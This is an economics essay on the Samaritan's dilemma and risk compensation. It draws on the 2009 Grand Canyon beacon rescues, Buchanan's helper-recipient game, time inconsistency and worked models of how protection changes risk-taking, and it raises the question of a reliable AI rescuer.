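# The Samaritan's Dilemma and Risk Compensation Under a Reliable Rescuer

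## Rescue, risk and the terms used to describe them

The Samaritan's dilemma is a problem in economics and game theory about help that people expect. Once someone is in need, the helper's best choice is to help. Knowing this, the other person does less to stay out of need. The helper may then bear the burden of dangers that its own help encouraged. Risk compensation is a related idea from safety research: people behave more dangerously because an activity has become safer. Both ideas matter wherever people can count on a rescuer, meaning any person, institution or machine that reduces the harm to others once danger or loss has arisen. A mountain rescue team is a rescuer in this sense, as is a central bank that lends to failing banks. An AI system that stepped in to stop accidents would also be one.

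A 2009 call for help from a remote part of Grand Canyon National Park involved most of what the terms in this section describe. An emergency centre in Houston received the call on the evening of 23 September from a SPOT, a pocket-sized satellite device that transmits its position and a preset message at the push of a button. Two men and their two teenage sons had rented it. According to the National Park Service's *Hikers Evacuated After Three SPOT Activations In Three Days* (2009), darkness kept rangers from reaching them by helicopter until the next morning. By then the four had walked about a mile and a half to a water source. Their only trouble had been a lack of water, and they declined rescue.

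That evening they called for help again, this time with the button marked "911". *This Third Time Was Anything But Charming* (National Parks Traveler, 2009), an account based on the park's information, describes what followed. A state helicopter flew in with a crew wearing night-vision goggles. The crew found that the water tasted salty and that the hikers feared dehydration, but judged that there was no emergency. They refused to fly the hikers out in the dark and gave them drinking water. The next morning the group called a third time. A park helicopter carried all four out, and all four refused medical assessment. The leader was cited for creating a hazardous condition.

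They had most likely been on the Royal Arch Loop, a five-day route with a rappel near the river and no reliable water along one of its trails. The National Park Service's *Royal Arch Loop* recommends the route to experienced canyon hikers and notes that many people consider it the hardest established hike on the canyon's south side. The leader had reportedly hiked in the canyon once. The other man had never hiked there and had very little backpacking experience.

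Tracie Cone of the Associated Press, in *Responders fear misuse of 'Yuppie 911' beacons* (2009), wrote that the group carried the beacon "just in case". When someone asked the leader what they would have done without the SPOT, he answered, "We would have never attempted this hike." The beacon would have been pure protection if the group had planned to take the same route without it, but carrying it also influenced their decision to go. One remark from an embarrassed hiker is thin evidence about hikers in general, though it clearly describes how risk compensation works.

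On this account, the group gave up care, which means whatever a person, firm or state spends or gives up to make a disaster less likely. In the canyon, care could have meant carrying more water, learning the skills first, or walking an easier trail. People may take less care for several reasons, which have different names.

### Risk compensation, moral hazard and the Samaritan's dilemma

Risk compensation can happen without a second person. A climber with a stronger rope tries a harder pitch, and a driver with better brakes takes a bend a little faster. Even if they bear the full financial and physical consequences of a mistake, they have a reason to accept more danger because the same behaviour is now less likely to end badly. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous with a 1975 study of car safety rules. The Grand Canyon group fits the pattern, since a button that summons a helicopter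 makes death on a dry trail less likely, regardless of who pays for the flight.

Moral hazard means taking less care when someone else will bear part of the loss. In the standard example, a household fully insured against theft has less reason to buy a good lock, though the house is no safer and may well be less safe. Backcountry rescue is similar in some ways. Search-and-rescue missions use public money and often volunteer labour, as the Sierra Club's *The Danger of a Life-Saving Device* notes, so a hiker who calls for a flight seldom faces its full cost. Economists use the term charity hazard when people neglect insurance or protection against a disaster because they expect relief aid to cover their losses.

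An insurer can protect itself by charging a higher premium, leaving the customer to pay the first part of any claim, or declining to renew the policy. The Samaritan's dilemma arises when a helper lacks that freedom, usually because refusing would hurt the helper more than helping does. The name alludes to the biblical parable of the traveller who stops for a wounded stranger, and it comes from James Buchanan's 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, which *The Independent Review* reprinted in 2025. *Samaritan versus rotten kid* (Dijkstra, 2007) explains that when the recipient acts first and the helper responds, a recipient who works less is needier and so receives more. He can therefore extract help by neglecting himself, and a helper who cares about him will provide it.

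Two features of the definition are easy to overlook. The first is that the dilemma harms the helper. A history-of-economics column in ProMarket observes that economists mostly use the phrase for recipients who grow dependent on aid, while Buchanan's own point was that Samaritans can suffer lasting harm as well. Sescon, in *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma*, likewise defines the dilemma by the helper's loss, in which the helper loses more than the cost of the gift it meant to make. The second feature is that the help must substitute for the recipient's own effort. Sescon argues that the dilemma disappears when help and effort complement each other. For example, a free course in desert navigation is worth most to the hiker who then uses it, and gives nobody a reason to be less prepared.

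Changing the canyon story shows how the three terms differ. Suppose the four hikers had known that they would be billed for every flight. This would have removed their financial moral hazard, but they might still have chosen the Royal Arch Loop, because a large bill is better than dying of thirst. Risk compensation would remain. Suppose instead that a private company had sold them a rescue subscription at a flat fee, with the right to cancel it after one frivolous call. The company would face moral hazard, as any insurer does, but no Samaritan's dilemma, because it could stop serving them. The real rescuers had much less freedom to refuse. The Sierra Club notes that once a call has come in, the agency often has a legal obligation to attempt a response, whichever button the caller pressed. A dispatcher looking at a set of coordinates after dark also cannot tell whether the caller has a broken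 leg or only salty water. The helicopter crew did refuse once, on the second night, but the group called again the next morning and got its flight.

A park might try to escape the dilemma by announcing, before the season opens, that no helicopter will fly for anything short of serious injury. If hikers believed this, fewer unprepared groups would set out. But once a group calls for help at nightfall, the policy has already failed to deter that group, and keeping to it might mean leaving someone to die. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent because it is best to announce in advance but no longer best to carry out when the time comes. The park would need a commitment, an arrangement that makes a rescuer carry out an announced policy even when it would then prefer not to.

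### More risk, more harm, and someone worse off

Critics of rescue and safety equipment tend to treat three questions as one: whether people take more risk, whether total harm rises, and whether anyone is worse off. Answering yes to one of these questions settles very little about the others.

In an invented example, hikers make 10,000 trips a year on a hard route and 10 of them die. Beacons then cut the chance of death on each trip from 10 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000. If nobody changed their behaviour, 4 people would die each year, so the expected benefit is 6 lives a year. The offset is the share of that expected benefit lost to changes in behaviour. It equals the actual deaths minus the deaths that would have occurred with unchanged behaviour, divided by the expected benefit. For simplicity, the only behaviour that changes is the number of trips, and the extra hikers would otherwise have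 stayed at home.

| Trips a year once beacons are in use | Deaths a year | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 | nil |
| 15,000 | 6 | one third (partial) |
| 25,000 | 10 | all of it (full) |
| 40,000 | 16 | twice the benefit (more than full) |

People take more risk in every row except the first, but total deaths exceed the 10 before beacons only in the last row. With 15,000 trips, there is real risk compensation, yet the beacons still save four lives a year. Evidence that hikers became bolder is therefore not enough to show that beacons do harm. An observer also needs to know how much bolder they became.

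The rise in deaths in the last row does not settle whether anyone is worse off. The hikers who would have gone anyway now run less than half their former risk. The people behind the other 30,000 trips gained a journey they wanted, at a risk they were willing to accept. If they judged that risk correctly and bear all of it themselves, nobody has lost by their own standards. Aviation is similar. Hardly anyone would board an airliner as dangerous as the earliest aeroplanes, so if all aircraft were like that, very few people would die in air crashes. Safer aircraft let millions of people fly, and some of them die in accidents that would otherwise never have happened. Few would call that a failure of aviation safety. Taking extra risks of this kind is one way people benefit from protection.

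The argument depends on two conditions, either of which can fail. First, the risk-taker has to understand the protection. A satellite device cannot supply water or teach anyone to rig a rappel, and on the first night in the canyon it could not bring a helicopter before morning. Someone who overestimates such a device may accept a danger he would have refused had he known the true odds. Second, the added risk has to stay with the person who chose it, which was clearly not the case in the canyon.

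### Who bears the added risk

Rescue seldom restores people to where they would have been had nothing gone wrong. The residual loss is the harm that remains with the person in danger after the rescuer has done what it can. The Sierra Club article describes a hiker in Wyoming whose thigh was cut open from groin to knee by a falling boulder. A quick response to her SPOT signal probably saved her life, but she still had the wound. The residual loss is important to the theory because it gives people a selfish reason to avoid disaster however good the rescuer is.

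Rescuers also bear part of the burden. When the Sierra Club piece appeared, 32 had died on missions in the history of the National Park Service. In 2009 a helicopter crashed in New Mexico while carrying an uninjured hiker who had been lost four miles from the trailhead, killing both the hiker and the pilot. Another crew flew into a Wyoming canyon at night, near a wildfire, because a man's wife kept receiving alarming messages from his SPOT. They found him by his campfire, apologising. He had been drinking and had wanted to send her something nice. Easy access to a rescuer can thus raise the rescuer's burden through careless calls, even if nobody chooses a harder route.

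The rest falls on bystanders, who neither chose the danger nor came to relieve it. An injured climber elsewhere may have to wait while the only available helicopter answers a call about salty water. A driver who feels safer and speeds up shifts some of the danger to pedestrians and others outside the car, who have no seat belts or airbags. Taxpayers who fund rescue services are also bystanders, though their cost is financial. The two teenage sons in the canyon, if they only followed their fathers, are closer to bystanders than to risk-takers.

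These distinctions affect what an observer should object to. Others have only a weak reason to interfere with an adult who understands the odds and endangers only himself. Rescuers have usually agreed to some danger, though presumably not to every danger, and an employer can train, equip and pay them for it. Bystanders have not agreed to any, so protection can be unjust even when it reduces the total number of deaths, if it moves deaths from the people who take the risks to people nearby.

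### What a powerful and reliable rescuer adds

The canyon's rescuers had limited power and could not always come. Their flights were dangerous, and darkness twice kept the park's helicopter away. According to the Sierra Club article, many people in search and rescue resist anything that looks like a promise of help, because weather, terrain and scarce crews make such a promise impossible to keep. Hikers may still expect rescue, encouraged by slogans such as one maker's "Get help anywhere in the world". An implicit guarantee is a widely held expectation of rescue that no law or contract promises.

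Without those limits, a rescuer would lose little by helping and would almost always succeed, and everyone would know in advance that the rescuer was there. Each of these properties has a separate effect.

A rescuer that risks no crew and spends almost nothing has little to lose from being exploited, so the harm to the helper, which is central to the Samaritan's dilemma, is smaller. But such a rescuer also loses its best excuse for refusing. Hikers can understand and plan around a crew's inability to fly in the dark. A rescuer that could help without danger or expense has no such reason to stand aside, so its threats to do so are hard to believe.

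When rescue is nearly certain, people have less to lose and so less selfish reason to take care. But it also takes more recklessness to undo the rescuer's work. In the example above, beacons prevented 60 per cent of deaths, and it took two and a half times as many trips to cancel the benefit. If a rescuer prevented 99 per cent of deaths, people would have to take on a hundred times as much risk to return deaths to their original level. Whether they would do so depends on how much fear had been holding them back, which varies greatly between activities. The calculation also assumes that the rescuer's failures stay rare and separate. A population that had given up its own precautions would be badly exposed if the rescuer failed everyone at once.

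Protection gives people an incentive to take risks only if they know about it in advance. A rescuer nobody had heard of would save people without changing how they behaved, because they choose their route before the accident. The canyon group's leader knew what was in his pack when he chose the trail. Since people act on what they believe about the rescuer, one with an exaggerated reputation can lead them to take more risk than it can handle.

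An AI system known to prevent disasters might come to have all these properties for individuals, firms and governments. Would people who knew of such a rescuer take greater risks, and would the added danger cancel much of the benefit of its help, or fall on others? And how could a rescuer that is unwilling to let people come to harm keep its help from being exploited?

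## Buchanan's game: why the helper keeps helping

Buchanan described the dilemma as a game between a helper, who gives or refuses, and a recipient, who works more or less. Each player ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The game has an active and a passive version, which differ only in how the helper ranks the outcomes.

### The active Samaritan

The active Samaritan wants to give and has already made this known. Sescon reproduces Buchanan's ranking, with the helper's number first in each cell:

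| | Recipient works more | Recipient works less |
|---|---|---|
| Helper gives | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Helper refuses | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The helper is happiest in the top left cell, where the gift goes to someone who is also making an effort. The recipient does well there too, but he prefers the top right cell, where he takes the gift and works less. In the bottom left, he works and lives on what he earns, while the helper wants to give but doesn't. In the bottom right, he neither works nor receives anything. Both rank this outcome last because he goes hungry and the helper has to watch.

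If the recipient works more, giving is worth 4 to the helper and refusing is worth 2. If the recipient works less, giving is worth 3 and refusing is worth 1. The helper does better by giving in either case, so giving is what game theorists call a dominant strategy. The recipient has no dominant strategy. He would work more if he expected a refusal, because he would get 2 instead of 1. But he can see that the helper will give, so he works less and gets 4 instead of 3. The game ends in the top right cell, where neither player can gain by changing course alone.

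It makes no difference who moves first. A helper who opened by refusing everyone would get the recipient to work, but would end up with a payoff of 2, which is worse than the 3 from being exploited. The helper would prefer to make the gift depend on the work.

### The passive Samaritan

A passive Samaritan would rather keep the money if the recipient is managing without it, and gives only because the result of refusing would be unbearable. In Sescon's description of this version, the helper's best reply is to give if the recipient works less and refuse if he works more. The recipient's best reply is to work less if the helper gives and more if the helper refuses. The numbers below are one ranking that produces those replies. Swapping the helper's 2 and 3 would not change the solution.

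| | Recipient works more | Recipient works less |
|---|---|---|
| Helper gives | 2, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Helper refuses | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

This game has two stable outcomes. In one, the recipient works and the helper keeps the money. In the other, the recipient works less and the helper pays. The helper prefers the first and the recipient prefers the second, and whoever moves first gets the outcome they prefer. If the recipient has already stopped working, the helper gets 3 by paying and 1 by refusing, and so pays. Sescon compares this to a ransom. If the helper refuses first and cannot reverse the decision, the recipient gets 2 by working and 1 by not working, and so works.

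Dijkstra turns the passive game into one with any amount of work and any size of gift. Let *x* be the recipient's effort, *y* the gift and *U* the recipient's own payoff. The helper cares about *U* and about what the gift costs. For any given gift, the helper wants the recipient to choose the effort that is best for himself, the point at which a little more work would neither raise nor lower *U*:

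∂U/∂x = 0

A recipient who already has the gift in hand chooses exactly this effort, so a helper who gives first has nothing to complain about. A recipient who moves first also considers how his effort will change the gift. He chooses the effort at which

∂U/∂x + (∂U/∂y)(dy/dx) = 0

More money makes him better off, so ∂U/∂y is positive. The gift shrinks as he works more, so dy/dx is negative. The first term must then be positive, so he stops working at a point where more work would still benefit him if the gift were fixed. Suppose a helper always covers half of any shortfall below £100 a week. Someone who earns £100 receives nothing, while someone who earns £60 receives £20 and has £80 to spend. Earning £40 less therefore leaves him only £20 worse off.

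Moving last is sometimes an advantage. The economist Gary Becker's rotten kid theorem, which Dijkstra sets beside the Samaritan's dilemma, implies the opposite for parents, that they should hand out money after the children have acted. Suppose a selfish son can do a job that costs him £10 and earns his mother £30. He will not bother if she has already paid his allowance. But if she has not yet decided how much to give him, she can repay his £10 and share the £20 that the family gains, so he does the job.

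Dijkstra finds that helpers do best by moving first when the other person's conduct affects only himself, and by moving last when he cannot change how much it costs them to make him better off. Someone who neglects himself lowers that cost, because each pound does more good to a poorer person. Rescue doesn't fit either condition neatly. A reckless hiker affects others by endangering the crew, and he also makes the rescue flight more worthwhile.

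### A rescue solved backwards

Buchanan wrote about work, but the same structure applies to precaution, and a post on the economics site Econlib summarises his argument in those terms. In a rescue the person in danger moves first and is either careful or reckless. The rescuer sees what has happened and either helps or refuses. With care in place of work, the active Samaritan's payoffs become:

| Person in danger | Rescuer | Rescuer's payoff | Person's payoff |
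|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Helps | 4 | 3 |
| Careful | Refuses | 2 | 2 |
| Reckless | Helps | 3 | 4 |
| Reckless | Refuses | 1 | 1 |

Solving such a game starts with the last decision, which is the rescuer's. If the person in trouble was careful, the rescuer gets 4 from helping and 2 from not helping, so he helps. If the person was reckless, the payoffs are 3 and 1, and he still helps. The person in danger can work this out beforehand, so he compares being careful and rescued, worth 3 to him, with being reckless and rescued, worth 4, and chooses to be reckless.

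Suppose the rescuer announces that it will help the careful and refuse the reckless. If people believed this, they would take care, because they would get 3 for being careful and only 1 for being reckless. The rescuer would get 4, its best outcome, and would never have to carry out the threat. But once someone has been reckless anyway, the rescuer still gets 3 for helping and 1 for refusing, as it did before the announcement. Anyone who knows the rescuer's preferences will therefore ignore the threat, even if it was sincere.

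This is the time inconsistency that the park faced with its no-helicopter rule. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem in 1977 in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, using a flood plain as one example. A government would prefer that nobody built there, and may say that it won't build levees. But once the houses are up, protecting them becomes the better policy, so people who foresee this build anyway. Schmidtchen (2002), in *To Help or Not to Help*, calls the Samaritan's dilemma "basically a time-inconsistency problem".

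### Refusing once to be believed later

A rescuer who expects to meet many people has a reason to refuse help that doesn't exist in a single encounter. As ProMarket recounts, Buchanan wanted Samaritans to act on this reason by showing "strategic courage", which meant bearing the pain of refusing now so that recipients would make an effort later. He thought modern people had grown too soft to do it.

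If the payoffs are treated as amounts and not just rankings, a rescuer who refuses a reckless person loses 2 points, the difference between 3 and 1. If everyone is careful from then on, the rescuer gains 1 point in each later encounter, the difference between 4 and 3. Refusing therefore leaves the rescuer better off overall if it produces more than two careful encounters, provided the rescuer values later encounters as much as the present one.

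But people must also believe that the next reckless person will be refused, and in a series with a known end they have no reason to. At the last encounter, the rescuer helps because there are no later encounters for a refusal to influence. Everyone knows this, so refusing at the second-to-last encounter wouldn't change what anyone expects, and the rescuer helps then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier encounter. It depends on common knowledge of rationality, meaning that both players are rational, each knows that the other is, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. *Rational Samaritans, Strategic Moves, and Rule-Governed Behavior* (Koboldt, 1995) examines what this assumption implies for a helper trying to change the recipient's incentives, in single and repeated games.

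Schmidtchen concludes that, of the remedies he considers, only handing the decision to an agent solves the dilemma, and that punishment within a repeated game does not. In the standard theory of games without a known end, however, care followed by help can be stable if both players value the future enough, because a rescuer who fails to punish one reckless act can expect to be exploited from then on. But exploitation in every round is also stable, and the game does not ensure that the players settle on the better pattern. A rescue service faces a further difficulty because a stranded climber may need it only once in his life and may not survive a refusal to learn from it. The benefit of refusing then depends on other climbers hearing about it and drawing the right conclusion.

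### Spending early because help will come later

Families can run into the same problem even when no one is idle or reckless. Lindbeck and Weibull (1988), Bernheim and Stark (1988) and Bruce and Waldman (1990) studied versions in which a person has a reason to spend too much and save too little now because he expects a caring relative to help him later.

Suppose a nephew has £100 to last him two years. If he enters the second year with less than £60, his aunt will give him half the difference. Suppose also that a given percentage change in spending matters equally to him in either year. Without his aunt, he would spend £50 a year. With her help, his best choice is to spend £80 in the first year and save £20. She then gives him £20, so he has £40 for the second year.

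The aunt is £20 poorer, and the nephew has also done worse than he could have. With the same £20, he could have spent £60 each year, which he prefers to £80 and then £40. Giving him the £20 at the start does not help if she cannot stop herself from giving again, because he would then spend £90, save £30 and collect another £15. In Buchanan's table the helper loses and the recipient gains, but in the savings version both can end up worse off than they needed to be.

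*A Dynamic Model of Altruistically-Motivated Transfers* follows a richer and a poorer person over an unlimited number of periods, so the richer person also chooses when to help. When the future is uncertain, one possible outcome is that the richer person waits until the other is constrained, which roughly means that his savings have run out. Waiting gives the richer person control over how the recipient spends the money, because the recipient could have used an earlier gift for something else. The Samaritan's dilemma still remains, and it distorts saving long before the richer person gives any money.

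### A helper who minds, but not enough

The aunt and the mountain rescuer both help because they care. In *Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*, Dughera and Marciano (2023) explicitly add altruism to Buchanan's model and find that it is not enough to create the dilemma. A helper who cared only about the recipient's happiness would be pleased to see him take the gift and rest, since that is what he likes best. So Dughera and Marciano also have to assume that the helper dislikes helping someone who gives nothing back.

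A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Let the recipient's payoffs be those in the active game. The helper counts each point of the recipient's payoff as one point of her own, pays half a point to help, and loses something more if she helps a person who works less. Her payoffs are then:

| Helper's distaste for being taken advantage of | Gives, recipient works more | Gives, recipient works less | Refuses, recipient works more | Refuses, recipient works less |
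|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.25 points | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 points | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

If the helper has no distaste for being used, her favourite outcome is the one in which the recipient works less, so there is no dilemma when he takes advantage of her. With a distaste of 1.25 points, she ranks the four outcomes in the same order as in Buchanan's active game. With 3 points, she would rather refuse than help someone who works less, and the recipient works because he knows this. The dilemma therefore arises when the helper resents being used, but not enough to refuse.

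Dughera and Marciano also find that more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to show strategic courage. In the same example, if the helper with the 3-point distaste came to care twice as much about the recipient, giving to him when he works less would be worth 4.5 to her and refusing only 2, so she would be back in the dilemma. In their model, the dilemma is also evolutionarily stable, which roughly means that once the pattern is common, people who behave differently do not do well enough to displace it.

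Buchanan would have objected even if the helper did not mind helping. According to ProMarket, he objected to the asymmetry of one person making an effort while the other does not. Someone who cares only about people's welfare has less reason to object. If helping is almost no burden to the rescuer and the rescuer does not resent it, their case against helping has to rest on harm to the people rescued or to others.

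### What the game assumes about people in need

ProMarket notes that Buchanan applied the same reasoning to people who enjoy public goods without paying for them, to polluters, and to criminals who are too costly to punish. In his essay, he called the recipients of help parasites. Marciano (2023), in *The Political Economy of Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*, describes the essay as pessimistic and marked by Buchanan's dim view of Western societies at the time.

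The game cannot support that description because it assumes that recipients would rather take help and do less, and shows only what follows if they do. The assumption is the 4 that the recipient assigns to the top right cell. Whether the people on a welfare roll or in a rescue log have this preference is an empirical question. Sescon matches different types of helper and recipient in twelve combinations and finds the dilemma in only two, the active and passive games. For example, someone who would have done little with or without help is not exploiting anybody.

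Sescon also looked for the pattern in data on Philippine households. Overall, people who received more in gifts and remittances worked less, as the dilemma predicts, but among those who already worked hard, transfers and working hours rose together. The overall result is consistent with recipients exploiting their helpers, but relatives also send money to people who cannot find work.

A recipient can exploit a helper only if the recipient had a choice. The man on the road to Jericho had been robbed and beaten, and refusing to help him afterward could not have made him more careful. *The Samaritan's Dilemma and the Welfare State* (1991), an essay from the Foundation for Economic Education, accepts that the Samaritan deserved praise and locates the problem in making his conduct a general rule. A rescuer rarely knows how much choice a person had, so refusing everyone who looks careless would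 punish some people for bad luck.

The recipient must also be fairly sure of the helper's preferences. In the rescue game, a careful person gets 3 for certain. If the payoffs are read as amounts and the rescuer will refuse the reckless with probability *q*, a reckless person can expect 4(1 − *q*) + 1*q*, or 4 − 3*q*. This is less than 3 once *q* is above one third, so a rescuer can deter recklessness by convincing people that the chance of refusal is higher than that. A machine that behaved the same way every time, in full public view, would leave less doubt about whether it would rescue the reckless than a human crew would.

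Finally, the table scores being rescued as if it were pleasant. Many people dislike being in need, and a rescued climber may still have a broken leg. If these losses take more than 1 point off the value of being reckless and rescued, that value falls below 3 and care becomes the better choice even when rescue is certain. The game also has only two choices, so it cannot show how much care people would take if they could choose something between the two.

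### A laboratory test of the recipient's side

People may also take care because they do not want to burden the person helping them. Knoller, Neuß and Peter (2021), in *How social preferences provide effort incentives in situations of financial support*, tested this with 162 participants in a Munich laboratory. Each of 108 players started with €5 and faced a lottery that paid either €10 or nothing. A player could spend some of the €5 to raise the chance of winning from 10 per cent to as much as 90 per cent. Players who lost received a support payment between nothing and €10, and all players knew its size before deciding how much to spend.

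A selfish player in the lottery had a clear reason to spend less as support rose. With no support, each extra 10 percentage points of winning chance was worth €1, and it made sense to spend €4 for an 80 per cent chance. With €5 of support, the same improvement was worth only 50 cents, and the sensible amount to spend fell to 60 cents, for a 30 per cent chance. With €10 of support, the player had no reason to spend anything.

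Half of these players were each paired with one of 54 other participants, who each had €20 and could promise to pay the support out of it. The remaining 54 players faced the same range of payments, but the rules set the support and there was no helper. Their effort fell as support rose, as the theory predicts. The researchers detected no moral hazard when another person had offered the money. Players with a helper had expected wealth that was 5.5 per cent higher and 37.3 per cent less volatile than that of players without one.

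This weakens the assumption that recipients take whatever they can get, at least among strangers playing for small sums. It is only a partial test of Buchanan's game, because the helpers made binding promises before the recipients chose their effort, so no helper had to decide whether to refuse a reckless person already in trouble.

Knoller and colleagues infer that moral hazard is more likely when people associate support with an abstract entity than with another individual. That would be a problem for a government or a rescue agency, but the experiment tested the inference only indirectly, because the second group saw only what they would receive if they won or lost and weren't told that any of it was help.

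## How protection changes the amount of risk people choose

Real precautions come in degrees, unlike the choices in Buchanan's game. Rescue does too, since it may remove half of a loss or nearly all of it. When a person can choose any amount of care, simple arithmetic shows how much less care they take because of a rescuer and whether the rescue is still worth having.

### Care when a rescuer covers part of the loss

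This illustration uses invented numbers. A person spends *x* on care, and the chance of disaster is 0.2e^(−x). With no care the chance is 20 per cent, and each further unit of spending cuts whatever chance remains by about 63 per cent. A disaster causes a loss of 100. A rescuer removes a share *r* of it, and the person bears the rest. The person picks the *x* that minimises the cost of care plus the expected residual loss:

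x + 0.2e^(−x)(1 − r)100

More care is worth buying as long as the last penny spent saves more than a penny of expected loss. The person therefore stops at the point where

0.2e^(−x)(1 − r)100 = 1

The left side of this equation is the expected residual loss, so the person buys care until that loss falls to 1, whatever the rescuer's share. If the loss is already below 1 without any care, the person buys none.

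| Share of the loss removed (*r*) | Spending on care | Chance of disaster | Expected residual loss | Person's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1% | 1 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.30 | 2% | 1 | 3.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 10% | 1 | 1.69 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 20% | 0.2 | 0.20 |

With a rescuer who removes nine tenths of the loss, disasters are ten times as common and the person loses a tenth as much in each. The higher frequency fully offsets the protection, so his expected residual loss is unchanged. He still gains, because he spends 0.69 on care instead of 3.00.

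Above *r* = 0.95 he already takes no care, so any further protection reduces his losses. At *r* = 0.99 the expected residual loss is 0.2, but disaster now strikes one time in five. If the rescuer failed without warning, his expected loss would be 20, compared with 1 for someone who had never had a rescuer and had taken care accordingly.

### Adding the rescuer's costs

The table does not include the cost of rescues. At *r* = 0.9 the person needs help one time in ten. If a rescue costs 5, the rescuer can expect to spend 0.50, and their combined total is 2.19 (0.69 for care, 1 for residual loss and 0.50 for rescue). Without a rescuer the total was 4.00, so the arrangement is worthwhile.

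If a rescue costs 50, the rescuer can expect to spend 5 and the total rises to 6.69. The two of them would have been better off if rescue had never been available, because the expectation of rescue adds nine disasters to every hundred occasions, and those disasters cost more than the care that would have prevented them. The Samaritan's dilemma is that once a disaster has happened, the rescuer still does well to help, because spending 50 saves 90.

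In this example, the break-even point is a rescue cost of about 23. Below that, the savings on care outweigh the cost of the extra rescues. Between 23 and 90, each rescue is worth carrying out, but the arrangement as a whole is not worthwhile. Above 90, the rescuer would do better to refuse, so a threat to refuse would be believable.

Even if a rescue costs 50, there are better responses than abolishing the service. If the person kept spending 3.00 on care and the rescuer still came when needed, the total would be 3.60, compared with 4.00 without a rescuer. The total is lowest, at 3.48, when he spends 2.48 on care. He would choose that amount if he had to pay the 50 himself, which is the economic case for charging for rescue.

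### A gift of safety or a discount on danger

The full offset in the first three rows depends on the formula used for the chance of disaster, and other formulas give different results. Suppose the chance were 0.2/(1 + x), so that extra care loses its effect more quickly. A rescuer who removed half the loss would lower the expected residual loss from 4.47 to 3.16. With unchanged care it would have fallen to 2.24, so the reduction in care offsets about 41 per cent of that fall.

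Suppose a person faces a possible loss of 100, and the only precaution available costs 2 and cuts the chance of disaster from 20 per cent to 1 per cent. Without a rescuer he takes it, because his expected total cost is 3 with the precaution and 20 without it. If a rescuer removes 90 per cent of the loss, his expected total cost is 2.1 with the precaution and 2.0 without it, so he skips it. His expected residual loss is now 2, twice what it was without the rescuer. His riskier choice has more than cancelled the rescuer's protection against loss, although he is still better off because his expected total cost has fallen from 3 to 2.

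Peltzman's theory of driving also leaves open the size of the offset, which has to be measured. Vrolix (2006) explains in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* that Peltzman assumed drivers trade safety against "driving intensity", which includes speed and thrills. When a device makes crashes less deadly, drivers give up less safety for the same intensity, so they choose more of it.

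Vrolix also describes a later version by Dulisse, in which a safety device works like a gift of extra safety. The driver trades part of the gift for a faster journey and keeps the rest, much as someone given free groceries might spend some of the savings on clothes. He takes more risk than he needs to but probably ends up safer than before, so on this view the added risk usually offsets only part of the device's benefit.

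Protection can also work like a discount on danger, with the largest savings for the people who take the most risk. The economist Philip Trammell built a model of this in 2024, with AI developers as his running example, though the actor could be anyone deciding how far to push a dangerous activity. Let *C* be the level of the activity and *S* the amount of safety. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S). An actor who survives gets *C* + *k*, and one who does not gets nothing, so the actor chooses *C* to maximise

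e^(−C/S)(C + k)

The best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, or no activity at all if *S* is below *k*. The constant *k* measures how much better it is to survive without the activity than to suffer the catastrophe. Someone content to stay at home has a high *k*. With *k* = 1, the results are:

| Safety (*S*) | Chosen activity (*C*) | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
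| 8, if *C* cannot exceed 3 | 3 | 69% |

Doubling safety (*S*) from 2 to 4 lowers the chance of survival from 61 to 47 per cent. The chance would have risen to 78 per cent if the actor had kept activity (*C*) at 1. When *S* doubles, each extra unit of activity reduces the actor's chance of survival by half as large a proportion, so the actor increases *C* until *C* + *k* has also doubled, from 2 to 4. Since *k* stays at 1, *C* triples, and danger grows faster than safety. The actor has made no mistake, because a 47 per cent chance of 4 is worth more on average than a 61 per cent chance of 2.

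If *k* is zero, the actor regards life without the activity as no better than the catastrophe. Activity then rises in proportion to safety, and survival stays at 37 per cent, so the offset is full. If *k* is negative, the actor would rather suffer the catastrophe than go without the activity, as a desperate patient might feel about a risky operation. Such an actor already takes so much risk that its activity rises less than proportionally with safety, so the offset is partial.

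The cap in the last row represents activities with limited gains. At *S* = 8 the actor would like to choose 7, but anything beyond 3 is impossible or brings no benefit. Once activity reaches the cap, more safety no longer increases it, so new improvements are not offset. Trammell expects survival in such cases to fall at first, as safety draws people into the activity, and then to rise.

He uses the cap to explain why stock-car racing and airline travel may respond differently to safety. Driving slightly faster makes a racing driver noticeably more likely to win, so fear of a crash may be keeping him well below the speed he would otherwise choose. An airline that flew as recklessly as possible would save its passengers little more than a few minutes and part of the fare. When protection improves, the racing driver therefore has much more to gain from taking extra risks than the airline does.

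Trammell's conditions for a more than full offset are therefore that life without the activity is better than the catastrophe, and that, because of the danger, people do far less of the activity than they would if safety were no concern. The protection must also make high levels of activity safer, not just moderate ones. A helmet that works only at low speeds gives a cyclist little reason to ride fast. Trammell thinks most offsets in practice are partial, partly because these conditions often fail. People also take time to respond, and until they do, the protection has its full effect.

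Economists had earlier doubted that well-informed people would take on enough extra risk to more than cancel the benefit of protection. In *The Lulling Effect*, Viscusi (1984) thought this outcome was hard to produce in a model close to Peltzman's, but conceivable if people misjudged the chance of an accident. In Trammell's model, the actor judges the risks correctly and still ends up less likely to survive.

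### Wilde's target level of risk

Wilde (1982), in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, made the much stronger claim that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk that a population is willing to accept. In his view, people compare the risk they perceive with this target level and change their behaviour until the two match. A safety measure that doesn't change the target can therefore lower the accident rate only until people notice the reduced risk and adjust.

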